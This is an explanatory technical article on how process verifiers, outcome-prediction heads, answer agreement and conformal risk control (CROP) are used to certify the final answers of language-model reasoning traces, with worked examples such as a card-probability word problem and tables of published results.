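# Certifying the final answers of AI reasoning traces with outcome predictors and answer agreement

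## What it means to certify the final answer of a reasoning trace

Language models usually solve problems in mathematics, science and programming by writing out intermediate steps before they give an answer. The steps and the final answer together form a reasoning trace. A certificate is a decision to accept something with a stated bound on the probability of a named error. For a final answer, the error is that the answer is wrong. A common way to check a trace is to score each step, but a trace can pass that check and still end in a wrong answer. Two additional checks are meant to catch these wrong answers: a learned predictor of whether the answer is right, and a test of whether independently sampled solutions reach the same answer.

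*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) uses a grade-school word problem as an illustration. James has 30 fire, 20 grass and 40 water Pokémon cards. He loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards. What is the percentage chance, to the nearest integer, that a randomly picked card is a water card? A model's trace runs roughly as follows. James starts with 90 cards. After the loss, 32 water cards remain. After the purchase, the total is 90 + 14 = 104. The chance is 32/104, or 30.77 percent, so the answer is 31. Each of these statements is a step, and 31 is the final answer. The arithmetic is right, but the total of 104 still includes the 8 lost cards. James has 96 cards, so the correct answer is 33.

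Anyone who has the answer key can grade this trace without statistics, by comparing 31 with 33. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the settings where a program can do the checking by matching an answer against a reference, executing code, or verifying the states of a formal proof. A learned certificate adds little in these settings, though each check has limits. Tests cover only the inputs that someone wrote down, and a proof checker verifies only the formal statement, which may not be a faithful translation of the question. Certification is harder in deployment, when a user asks a question because nobody has the answer yet. Any assurance must then come from other questions whose answers are known.

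### The checks and where they came from

A process verifier, also called a process reward model (PRM), scores each step of a trace for correctness. Some versions score prefixes, meaning the trace up to a given step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) does this on the grounds that every step after the first error inherits that error, so the correctness of a later step on its own is ill-defined. An outcome head learns to predict the probability that a completed trace's final answer is correct. It is trained on sampled solutions to problems with known answers, each marked right or wrong by its final answer alone. A future-outcome predictor estimates the chance that a given model, continuing from an unfinished trace, will reach the correct answer. Self-consistency, which needs no training, samples several traces for the same problem and takes the most frequent final answer, called the modal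 answer.

These tools appeared within about two years. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems, and trained an outcome verifier to pick the best of 100 sampled solutions. This improved results about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) achieved a similar kind of gain with voting alone. With 40 samples per problem, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on GSM8K rose from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Later that year, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers. Training on final answers alone and imitating human-written solutions produced similar error rates, with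 23.5 and 22.3 percent of answers wrong. Among the correct answers, however, 19.8 percent had flawed steps under answer-only training, compared with 11.4 percent under imitation. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps for the harder MATH dataset. Its process verifier picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of test problems, beating both an outcome verifier and majority voting.

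### Four cases

A trace can reach a right or wrong answer whether its steps are all sound or include a flaw. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted how often each of these four combinations occurred in 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems sampled from Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. They judged every step separately. Their published counts add up to 997.

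| Steps | Final answer | Traces counted by Xie and colleagues | Check that should stop the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sound | Right | 194 | None |
| At least one flawed | Right | 194 | Process verifier |
| All sound | Wrong | 18 | Outcome head or answer agreement |
| At least one flawed | Wrong | 591 | Any of them |

Flawed steps behind a right answer can look strange. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a man who changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly finds that he uses 12 masks in two days, but writes along the way that "there are 2 days in a day". Such cases become more common as problems get harder. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts mark the first error in model-written solutions, and found one in 3.5 percent of the right-answer solutions on GSM8K and in 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level set.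 *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports a lower figure under a stricter notion of bad reasoning, with 66 of 996 right-answer traces scoring very low on process quality. Whether to accept these traces depends on what the user wants. A teacher would reject them, but someone who needs only the number loses a good answer each time a process verifier does so, and on the Omni-MATH sample even a perfect process verifier would reject about half of the right answers.

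Even a perfect process verifier would certify some wrong answers. It would accept 212 traces, and 18 of those, about 8.5 percent, have sound steps but a wrong answer. For certification, that share matters more than the 18 traces' share of all 609 wrong answers, which is only 3 percent. A real verifier does worse because it also misses flaws. If it missed the flaws in just 5 percent of the 591 traces in the last row, it would accept about 30 more wrong answers.

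The figure of 18 is uncertain because it depends on what the judge counts as a flaw. Zheng and colleagues found wrong answers with no step error in fewer than 1 percent of cases, and discarded those cases. Their annotators had reference solutions, and their definition of an error includes misunderstood problems and missing conditions. A definition that broad makes it nearly impossible for sound steps to lead to a wrong answer. Lightman and colleagues went further when they chose traces to label, assuming that a highly scored trace with a wrong answer must contain at least one step that the verifier had misjudged. This assumption is reasonable for finding useful training data, but less safe for a deployed verifier, which has no reference solution and may define errors more narrowly than an expert would.

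The last column of the table describes the purpose of each check, which the check can fail to achieve in practice. Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome-trained verifier agreed with human labels on the steps 85 percent of the time, but with the answer labels it had trained on only 77 percent of the time. Their explanation is that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer, though they caution that this may be true only of grade-school mathematics. Where it holds, an outcome head will tend to pass the same 18 traces as a process verifier. Agreement among samples relies on the hypothesis, stated by Wang and colleagues, that correct lines of reasoning tend to converge on one answer more than incorrect ones do. It gives no protection when the model makes the same mistake in most of its samples.

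### How sound steps can end in a wrong answer

The simplest cause is a misread question. Suppose a model reads the card problem as asking how many water cards James has left. It computes 40 − 8 = 32 and answers 32. The step is correct and the answer follows from it, but the problem asked for something else.

Omissions are a closely related problem. A model asked to find every solution of x² = 9 may correctly show that 3 is a solution but leave out −3. The card trace leaves out a quantity, the loss, instead of a case. Whether its line "90 + 14 = 104" counts as sound depends on what the verifier compares it with. The sum is correct, and the line follows from the earlier ones if one forgets the loss. The verifier can find the omission only by comparing the line with the problem statement.

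A trace may also be incomplete because the model reached its length limit. Xie and colleagues report that on AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems, 48.1 percent of the traces from one training method kept rewriting and rechecking earlier steps, often without finishing. An automatic grader that finds no final answer in such a trace, or picks up a provisional one, will mark it wrong even if every step so far was correct.

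The label itself is sometimes wrong. In one sample problem from Cobbe and colleagues, a party has 36 sodas, and three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. They drink 22 in total, which leaves 14. The reference solution adds an extra 3 to the sum and gets 11, so a grader would mark a correct trace as wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2 percent of their problems contain breaking errors. Li and colleagues note that rule-based checkers can also reject an answer that is equivalent to the reference. These errors affect both the training of the outcome head and the threshold for accepting its predictions, because both rely on the same kind of label.

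Finally, the stated answer may not follow from the steps. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) calls this an unfaithful conclusion and gives the example of a model that derives x = 5 and then states x = 7. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) induces the same failure by having a user push a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. In some runs, Qwen3-32B's trace still reached the right option, but the model then gave a wrong one. In 84 percent of those runs, the correct letter was the model's most probable choice just before it answered. Uesato and colleagues treat the final answer as the last step of the trace, so a process verifier that follows their convention should flag the mismatch, but one that stops scoring before the answer line cannot.

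A trace can also start with sound steps and go wrong near the end, where a careful check of the steps could find the error. In *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025), models finished a trace again from various intermediate points, and on some problems most of the new answers were right although the original one was wrong. A misread question is harder to catch because the trace is consistent throughout.

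### Ranking, probability and certificate

All of these checks produce a score, which people use for different purposes. The least demanding is ranking, where the score is used to pick the best of several candidate solutions. Lightman and colleagues evaluated their verifiers this way. They multiplied the step probabilities to get one score per trace, so that five steps at 0.98 each give about 0.90, then selected the highest-scoring trace for each problem and checked its answer. Ranking depends only on the order of the scores, not their size.

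A score can rank right answers above wrong ones and still be inaccurate as a probability. Suppose an outcome head scores ten traces. The five with right answers get 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, and the five with wrong answers get 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94. The ranking is perfect, since every right answer scores above every wrong one. But the scores average 0.945, so if they were accurate probabilities, nine or ten of the answers should be right, and only five are. A user who accepted every answer scoring 0.90 or above would expect at most one in ten to be wrong, but half would be. Conversely, a head that gives all ten traces 0.5 is correct on average but doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

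One can repair the first head by mapping its scores to observed frequencies, which leaves the order intact. The result is still an estimate, and it may be off when the data behind it are few. A certificate has to allow for that. It needs a calibration set, which is a collection of labelled examples held out from training and used to set the acceptance threshold. Conformal risk control, the method that Cheung and colleagues build on, gives a simple rule for doing this. For each possible threshold, count the calibration traces that it would accept despite a wrong answer. Call that number k, and let n be the size of the calibration set. The rule picks the most permissive threshold for which

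(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the error level one is willing to tolerate. The extra 1 in the numerator stands for the possibility that the next case is a failure.

In the example, a threshold just below 0.95 accepts no wrong answers, but with only ten calibration traces the bound is still 1/11, about 9 percent. A bound of 5 percent requires at least 19 calibration traces, and a bound of 1 percent at least 99, even if the score makes no mistakes on them. The bound limits the probability that a new trace has a wrong answer and the procedure accepts it. This differs from selective risk, which is the share of wrong answers among the accepted traces. The type of error the bound covers matters just as much. Cheung and colleagues bound the chance that the opening steps they retain contain an annotated error, and they state that this does not certify the final answer.

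The rule also assumes exchangeability. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines this as the joint distribution of the calibration cases and the future case staying the same under any reordering. If the new question were shuffled in among the old ones, nothing in the data would identify it as new. This holds, for example, when all the questions are independent draws from the same source, the same model answers them under the same prompt, and the same procedure labels them. Even then, the bound is an average over calibration sets and future questions, so a particular accepted answer may be far less reliable than the average. A new model, a changed prompt or a harder run of questions can break the assumption, and the threshold must then be reset using fresh labels.

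## How step verification is certified, and why the answer can still be wrong

Certifying the steps of a trace requires a process verifier to score them and a set of labelled traces to set the score threshold for acceptance. The labels used to train the verifier and set the threshold describe steps, and they don't have to show whether the final answer was right.

### Where step labels come from

People are the most direct source of labels. In the study by Lightman and colleagues, annotators read model-written solutions and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. A negative label meant the step was incorrect or unreasonable. The neutral label covered doubtful cases, such as a step that is technically valid but a poor idea. The verifier learned to predict the label at the end of each step. Training used the labels only up to the first incorrect step, which kept the cost down and made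 the comparison with answer-only training fairer. The training data therefore contain no labelled example of a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake, so the verifier's scores after an error are extrapolation.

Sampling can replace the annotators. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that a method called Math-Shepherd labels steps automatically with Monte Carlo rollouts. A model continues the solution several times from a given step, and a program compares each resulting answer with the reference. If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the step might get a label of 0.75. The label estimates how likely this particular model is to succeed from that step, which is also what a future-outcome predictor estimates. It doesn't measure whether the step is sound, because the model may recover from a flawed step or fail to finish a hard problem from a sound one.

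A stronger model can also act as the judge. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, Google's Gemini-3-Pro labelled the steps of about 33,000 traces, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B learned to reproduce its labels. Both models received the correct final answer as input, so this verifier only works on questions whose answers are already known.

A risk threshold set with one of these kinds of label may mean little for another. Cheung and colleagues ran one fixed process verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on six datasets and measured how often it gave a flawed step a higher risk score than a sound one. It did so 93 percent of the time on human-labelled data from Lightman and colleagues, but only 45 percent of the time on Math-Shepherd data, slightly worse than guessing. The traces in the two datasets also differ, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

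### From step scores to a trace score

A verifier scores each step, but a decision about the whole trace needs a single number. The card problem from the previous section, where the trace counted 104 cards instead of 96, shows how much depends on how the scores are combined. Cheung and colleagues publish a risk score for each step, where a higher score means an error is more likely.

| Step | Risk score |
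|---|---|
| 1. At the start: 30 + 20 + 40 = 90 cards | 0.004 |
| 2. Water cards after the loss: 40 − 8 = 32 | 0.000 |
| 3. Total after the purchase: 90 + 14 = 104 | 0.473 |
| 4. There are still 32 water cards | 0.921 |
| 5. The chance is 32/104 × 100 | 0.043 |
| 6. That comes to 30.77 | 0.023 |
| 7. Rounded: 31 | 0.004 |
| 8. Final answer: 31 | 0.000 |

The error is in step 3. The verifier gave that step a middling score and its highest score to step 4, which is true. Steps 5 to 8 follow correctly from the wrong total, and their scores are close to zero. The wrong answer has a risk score of 0.000.

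Suppose each risk score is one minus the probability that the step is correct, as it is for the verifier that Cheung and colleagues use on GSM8K. Multiplying the eight probabilities, as Lightman and colleagues do, gives the trace a score of 0.04. Taking the lowest probability gives 0.08, averaging all eight gives 0.82, and using only the last step gives 1.00. A user who accepted traces scoring above 0.8 would reject this one under the first two rules and accept it under the other two.

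The product of the step scores is the probability that all the steps are correct, provided that each score is the probability that its step is correct given that the earlier ones are. The product falls as the trace gets longer, so twenty steps at 0.98 each give 0.67. The minimum stays at 0.98 for any number of such steps, but it doesn't distinguish a trace with one doubtful step from a trace with six. Averaging gives a flawed trace credit for its good steps, a weakness that *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* reports in its own verifier. Using only the last step's score can work only if that score reflects earlier errors, which it clearly does not here. Lightman and colleagues also used their outcome verifier's score at the end of the trace, but they had trained that verifier on answer labels.

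### How CROP certifies the opening steps

The procedure that Cheung and colleagues propose, CROP (Conformal Reasoning Output Prefixes), does not merge the scores at all. It keeps the opening steps of a trace and stops before the first one whose risk score exceeds a threshold λ. If R_t is the risk score of step t, the number of steps it keeps is

M(λ) = the largest m such that R_t ≤ λ for every t ≤ m.

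In the card example, the threshold was 0.156. Steps 1 and 2 scored below it and step 3 did not, so the certified prefix is the first two steps. Low scores after step 3 make no difference because CROP stops there. Given the question and this prefix, a model computed 90 − 8 + 14 = 96 and gave the correct answer, 33.

CROP chooses λ using calibration traces with labelled steps. A trace counts as a failure at a given λ if the prefix of steps kept includes an annotated error. Raising λ never shortens the prefix, so an error that has entered it stays in. Each flawed trace therefore has a tipping point, which is the highest risk score up to and including its first annotated error. The card trace's tipping point is 0.473, so it fails at every λ from 0.473 up and at none below. A trace without annotated errors never fails. Cheung and colleagues call this one-way loss monotone, and their proof depends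 on this property.

CROP then sets the threshold with the conformal risk control rule given earlier, (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where k now counts these failures. With n = 99 calibration traces and α = 0.05, the rule allows up to four failures, since (4 + 1)/100 = 0.05. Suppose that 15 of the 99 traces contain an annotated error and that the five lowest tipping points among them are 0.05, 0.09, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.16. If CROP considers thresholds in steps of 0.01, it uses 0.15, where four traces fail, because at 0.16 a fifth fails and the left-hand side rises to 0.06. If no threshold meets the target, CROP keeps nothing.

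The 5 percent bound comes from ranking the new trace together with the other 99 by tipping point. If the new trace fails at the chosen threshold, it is one of at most five traces with tipping points at or below that threshold, so it ranks among the five lowest of the 100. Under exchangeability, the new trace is equally likely to hold any rank, so the chance that it fails is at most 5 in 100. Ties are broken at random.

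The guarantee comes from the calibration, so it doesn't require a good verifier, but a better verifier lets CROP keep a longer prefix. When Cheung and colleagues used random numbers as risk scores on GSM8K, annotated errors appeared in 4.3 percent of the prefixes, within the 5 percent target, but CROP kept only 27 percent of each trace on average. With the process verifier, it kept 82 percent, at a measured risk of 5.1 percent.

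A verifier that ranks steps better does not always keep more of them. Adding other features to the process verifier on GSM8K raised the chance of ranking a flawed step above a sound one from 87 to 88 percent, but the share of each trace kept fell from 82 to 63 percent. CROP stops at the first high score and discards the rest of the trace, so a false alarm removes more of the trace the earlier it occurs.

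### Results on Arithmetic and GSM8K

The main experiments used 1,500 traces on nested arithmetic expressions and 1,319 on GSM8K, all from a Llama model. Cheung and colleagues used 60 percent of the traces to train the risk scores that needed training, 20 percent for calibration and 20 percent for testing, and repeated the split 20 times. On GSM8K this leaves about 264 calibration traces, so the rule allows 12 failures at α = 0.05.

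When both methods were calibrated to the same 5 percent risk, CROP kept more steps than whole-trace abstention, which keeps either the entire trace or none of it. CROP kept 97.2 percent of the steps on Arithmetic, compared with 95.8 percent for abstention, and 81.6 percent on GSM8K, compared with 77.9 percent. It also stopped closer to the first annotated error. On GSM8K the average distance was 11.7 percent of the trace's length, compared with 15.9 percent for abstention. At a stricter 2.5 percent target on GSM8K, abstention did slightly better, but the difference was within the noise. At a 10 percent target on Arithmetic, both methods kept every step, because only 8.3 percent of the traces contained an annotated error and accepting them all already met the target.

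CROP keeps more steps than abstention but certifies slightly fewer complete traces, and complete traces matter more to someone who wants a final answer. The answer comes last, so it falls inside the certified part only when CROP keeps the whole trace. On the two datasets together, CROP kept 83.7 percent of traces in full, and abstention kept 86.5 percent. This makes sense if abstention accepts a trace only when every step is below the threshold. At the same threshold, CROP can then also fail on traces that abstention would have rejected, by keeping an early error and stopping at a later step, so it needs a stricter threshold to compensate.

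Cheung and colleagues also tested whether a certified prefix helps a model reach the right answer. Four models attempted each problem with one of four inputs: the question alone, or the question with either the full trace, the trace if abstention accepted it, or the CROP prefix. The table gives the accuracy with the CROP prefix and, in brackets, the difference in percentage points from the best of the other three inputs.

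| Repair model | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 88.7 (+5.32) | 88.3 (−0.91) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.4 (+1.02) | 87.6 (+0.95) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 85.0 (+5.53) | 87.4 (+1.83) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.4 (−1.18) | 73.9 (−1.18) |

CROP led in five of the eight settings. On flawed traces with wrong answers, prefixes that stopped exactly at the first error raised accuracy by 5.9 points over the question alone, while prefixes that included the error lowered it by 20.1 points. The gains may be partly due to the short token limit within which the models had to answer. In all four of the successful repairs that Cheung and colleagues describe in detail, the model given only the question reached that limit before it finished.

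Llama did worse with CROP on both datasets. It belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the traces, and it tended to repeat the original mistakes. On Arithmetic problems where the original answer was wrong, Llama gave the same wrong answer 74.3 percent of the time with the full trace, 31.8 percent with the CROP prefix and 12.8 percent with the question alone. Cutting the flawed steps prevented much of the repetition, but the remaining clean steps still made the model more likely to repeat the old answer.

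### Why a clean prefix does not certify the answer

In every cell of the table above, the bound on errors in the prefix was 5 percent, yet between 7.6 and 26.1 percent of the final answers were wrong. These results are consistent because the bound does not cover the final answer. According to Cheung and colleagues, it also does not cover whether the steps are true beyond what the annotations record, or whether the written steps actually led the model to its answer.

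The simplest reason is that the prefix may stop before the answer. This happened in about one trace in six, and CROP kept no steps at all for 6.4 percent of GSM8K traces. An empty prefix satisfies the certificate because it contains no errors. The certificate does not bound errors in what a model writes after the prefix. In one problem, three people have 341 cards in total. Smendrick has three times as many as PJ, and Becca has 12 more than Smendrick. CROP kept 14 correct steps, which establish that PJ has 47 cards and Smendrick has 141. Becca must therefore have 153. The next line of the original trace was 3 × 47 + 12 = 147, which is false, and CROP cut it. When Llama was given the 14 correct steps, it wrote the same false equation and answered 147. It had answered 153 when given only the question.

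When CROP keeps the whole trace, the answer is inside the certified part, but the bound still counts only annotated errors. A wrong answer can get through in two ways. Either the trace contains an annotated error that CROP failed to cut, which happens with probability at most α, or the trace has a wrong answer and no annotated error. Call the share of all traces of this second kind β. The chance that CROP keeps a whole trace with a wrong answer is then at most

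α + β.

In the counts by Xie and colleagues, β would be 18 of 997, or 1.8 percent, so a 5 percent step certificate would give a 6.8 percent bound on accepting a wrong answer. That bound is useful if β is known, but β can't be determined from step labels alone. Estimating it requires checking the answers too, and once they are checked, the calibration rule could count wrong answers as failures instead of step errors.

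Labeling mistakes also affect β. If an annotator overlooks the flaw in a trace with a wrong answer, the trace counts as clean, and CROP may keep it without penalty. The GSM8K labels came from a stronger model acting as judge, and according to Cheung and colleagues, the team that produced them did not report how many errors a human check would still find. The tested risks ranged from 4.3 to 5.1 percent across six datasets with very different kinds of label, which is good evidence that the calibration works. But the test used the same labels as the calibration, so it cannot show whether those labels are right.

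The 5 percent is also an average over all traces, most of which had no errors. When a trace did contain an annotated error, the prefix included it in roughly 30 to 38 percent of cases, depending on where the error came. The risk was 9.7 percent for traces of ten or more steps and 7.3 percent for the hardest arithmetic problems. It rose to 14.8 percent when Cheung and colleagues changed the task, training and calibrating on Arithmetic but testing on GSM8K.

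### How often steps and answers disagree

β depends on how strongly sound steps correlate with right answers, but most measurements concern the opposite mismatch, in which a flawed derivation reaches the right answer. For example, crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. In *PRIME*, Wang and colleagues collected answers from several models to 2,500 problems in science, mathematics and engineering, and human annotators found that 16.98 percent of the responses had a right answer and a flawed derivation.

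That percentage is a share of all responses. On the same basis, the counts by Xie and colleagues give 19 percent, which is close. The 66 low-scoring traces in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* are only 3 percent of its 2,100 traces. That figure is hard to compare with the others because it covers only traces that scored 3 or less on a scale from 0 to 10, and many traces with a single flawed step would score higher. The score also drops by up to three points when a trace is much longer or shorter than the reference solution, and the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.64 with human scores. Zheng and colleagues found a much higher rate of flawed derivations on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K, which suggests that the difficulty of the problems matters more than any of these differences in method.

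Verifiers often miss such flaws. For their benchmark, Wang and colleagues kept 2,530 responses that were hard to check, which they identified by having the open model GPT-OSS-120B judge each response eight times and keeping those with inconsistent verdicts. The best verifier they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 88.6 percent of the responses correctly, counting both derivation and answer. On responses with a right answer and a flawed derivation, the eight verifiers with reported results scored between 4.7 and 45.9 percent. CompassVerifier scored lowest, but it was built to compare final answers with a reference, so it could be expected to accept most of these responses. GPT-OSS-120B scored highest, and its figure probably understates its accuracy on ordinary responses, because the benchmark kept only those it had judged inconsistently.

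These misses do no direct harm to a user who wants only the answer, because the answers are right. But a verifier that overlooks more than half of the flaws in solutions with right answers may also overlook many in solutions with wrong answers, which would lead to false accepts. The percentages shouldn't be applied directly to those solutions, because the verifiers in *PRIME* had the reference answer, and a match with it may make a derivation look better than it is.

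A stricter threshold reduces false accepts, but it also discards correct steps. On GSM8K, lowering the target risk from 5 to 2.5 percent cut the share of steps that CROP kept from 81.6 to 54.2 percent. Roughly four in five of the GSM8K traces contained no annotated error, so most of the steps the stricter threshold removed were correct.

### Soundness and completeness in theory

In learning theory, a verifier makes a soundness error when it accepts an incorrect step and a completeness error when it rejects a correct one. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) study how many examples are needed to learn a verifier that makes few errors. They assume that a known family of candidate verifiers includes a perfect one, and that the first faulty step is marked in the training traces.

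Their easiest goal is a verifier that is wrong on at most a share ε of new traces from the same source. It is enough to pick any candidate that makes no mistakes on the training traces. A bad candidate, wrong on more than a share ε, survives m traces with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m. Adding this up over all |H| candidates gives a sufficient number of traces,

m = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where δ is the chance that the training sample is misleading. For a million candidates and ε = δ = 0.05, this is 337 traces. Because the number grows with the logarithm of the family's size, a trillion candidates would need fewer than twice as many.

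This guarantee holds only for traces like those in the sample. If a model uses the verifier's feedback to rewrite a failed step and resubmits the trace, the new trace no longer comes from the same source. Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal, which is that on most problems the verifier should reject every faulty trace, whatever its source, and still accept the correct ones. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the training data include all of them, the same formula applies, where m is now the number of problems.

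When a problem has many correct solutions and the learner sees one at random, the learner can safely accept a trace only if every candidate verifier that fits the data accepts it. The perfect verifier is one of these candidates, so the learner never accepts a faulty trace. But each of the other candidates may wrongly reject some correct solutions, and the learner needs examples to rule these candidates out. The number of examples now grows in proportion to |H|, the number of candidates. With a million candidates, the bound requires about 14 million examples to keep the share of rejected correct solutions to 5 percent. Balcan and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that this growth is unavoidable in general.

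Perfect soundness can therefore require many completeness errors. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) instead give the verifier a fixed budget for soundness errors as it learns from a stream of traces, and work out the fewest completeness errors it must make. For some families, allowing one more soundness error removes an arbitrarily large number of completeness errors. They still argue for a small budget, because later steps build on an accepted error, whereas a rejected correct step often only requires another attempt. CROP's α is also a budget for soundness errors, but as an average rate per trace. CROP does not limit completeness errors, so an empty prefix can satisfy it.

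Both papers point out that their verifiers do not check whether a trace completes the task. A perfect step verifier would accept the solution that misreads the card problem and stops at 32. The stronger 2025 goal can close this gap because it defines correct traces by a reference set. If that set contains only complete solutions with right answers, a sound verifier will reject every complete trace with a wrong answer. Trust in the final answer then depends on whoever checked the answers in the reference set.

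## Outcome heads that predict whether the answer is right

Step labels do not measure β, the share of traces with a wrong answer and no annotated error. An outcome head targets those traces directly because its labels depend only on the final answer.

### The parts of an outcome head

The input is the question followed by the whole trace, including the answer. A language model processes this text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, the model's last layer produces a hidden state, a list of usually a few thousand numbers that the model uses to predict the next token. A hidden state can depend on all the text up to its token, so the one at the last token of the answer can carry information about the question, the steps and the answer.

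The head turns this hidden state, h, into a probability. It multiplies each number in h by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through the sigmoid function σ, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) end their verifier with this layer in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*. To get labels, they append a prompt that makes the model state its answer in a box, then use the algebra program SymPy to check whether the answer equals the reference. Different forms of the same value count as equal, so "2 + 2" matches "4". The label y is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

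Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss,

L = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

The correct answer to the card problem is 33. If the sum is 2 for a trace that ends in 33, then p = 0.88 and the loss is −ln 0.88 = 0.13. If the sum is 1 for a trace that ends in 31, then p = 0.73 and the loss is −ln(1 − 0.73) = 1.31, ten times as large. The loss changes with the sum at a rate of p − y, which is −0.12 for the right trace and 0.73 for the wrong one, so training lowers the wrong trace's sum about six times as strongly as it raises the right trace's.

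This loss also pushes p towards the observed frequency of right answers. Suppose the head cannot distinguish between ten traces, and seven of them are right. The average loss is 0.76 if the head gives all ten a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if it gives them 0.5. The lowest average loss is 0.61, at exactly 0.7. But minimizing the loss only makes the probabilities accurate for traces like those in the training data, and only if the head has enough data and flexibility to get close to the minimum.

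### From separate verifiers to heads on the generator

The 2021 verifier of Cobbe and colleagues was a second language model, usually as large as the generator that wrote the solutions. It was trained on about 750,000 labelled solutions, 100 sampled for each of 7,500 training problems. It made a prediction after every token, which was harder to learn but eventually worked better than a single prediction at the end. The single-prediction version soon overfitted. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that predicting throughout the solution encourages the verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorising the answer to each training problem.

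A separate verifier has to process every trace from the beginning, although the generator has already done so. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, OTV, that avoids this repetition. As a model generates text, it stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token in every layer. OTV adds one special token to the end of the trace, and this token draws on the stored results. A small trained adapter changes how the model processes that token, and a three-layer network turns the token's final hidden state into a score. The adapter is off while the model reasons, so it doesn't change the generated text. Each check takes one forward pass, about as much computation as generating one more token.

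*TrajSelector*, by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), also reuses the generator's computation, but only its last-layer hidden states. It splits the reasoning into steps at blank lines, takes the hidden state at the end of each step, and feeds these states to a scoring model with 0.6 billion parameters. The trace's score is the average of the step scores. Since there are no step labels, each step is labeled right or wrong in training according to its whole trace, and this label is often false. To absorb some of this noise, the scoring model predicts a neutral buffer class in addition to right and wrong. The loss is −ln(p_right + p_buffer) for a step from a right trace and −ln(p_wrong + p_buffer) for a step from a wrong one.

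In an ablation, the buffer improved accuracy over an ordinary two-class loss. But because of the buffer, the score, p_right, doesn't estimate the chance that the answer is right. A model that put every step in the buffer would have zero loss on all traces, with p_right at zero throughout. The score is therefore suitable for ranking traces, but getting a probability requires fitting one to the score afterwards. TrajSelector also scores only the reasoning, not the response that follows it, so it misses a stated answer that contradicts the steps.

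Generative verifiers use a language model's ordinary output instead of a new head. In the simplest version, the model reads the trace and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the probability it gives to "Yes" is the score. More elaborate versions write a critique before the verdict. A critique can redo a calculation, which is hard to do in a single forward pass, but it takes far more compute. With 128 traces and 1,000-token critiques, the verifier would have to generate 128,000 tokens, whereas OTV needs 128 forward passes. Kim and colleagues leave generative verifiers out of their comparison because the compute needed to train and run them is of a different order of magnitude.

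### Accuracy and cost

Zhuang and colleagues tested OTV on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition. They sampled 128 traces per problem, discarded the half with the lowest scores, and took a vote among the rest, weighting each vote by the trace's score. The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly for each of two generators, out of the three they tested.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, 2024 | Qwen3-4B, 2025 | DAPO-Qwen-32B, 2024 | DAPO-Qwen-32B, 2025 |
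|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trace | 60.3 | 46.7 | 51.8 | 36.4 |
| Unweighted vote | 75.4 | 66.5 | 66.7 | 41.8 |
| "Yes" probability from the generator itself | 79.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 42.6 |
| AceMath-RM-7B, a separate outcome verifier | 67.7 | 60.0 | 61.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process verifier | 78.2 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 46.8 |
| OTV | 83.3 | 69.3 | 70.8 | 49.6 |
| At least one right trace among the 128 | 91.5 | 83.1 | 83.8 | 68.8 |

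OTV did best in every column, but each edition of AIME has only 30 problems, so its 7.9-point lead over the unweighted vote in the first column amounts to two or three problems. The published error margins of one to two points come from redrawing traces for the same 30 problems and don't show how results would vary on other problems. The comparison also favours OTV because its adapter was trained on traces from the same generator it was tested on, while the 7-billion-parameter verifiers were used as released. But training data doesn't explain all of OTV's advantage, since a head without the adapter or access to the stored keys and values did worse.

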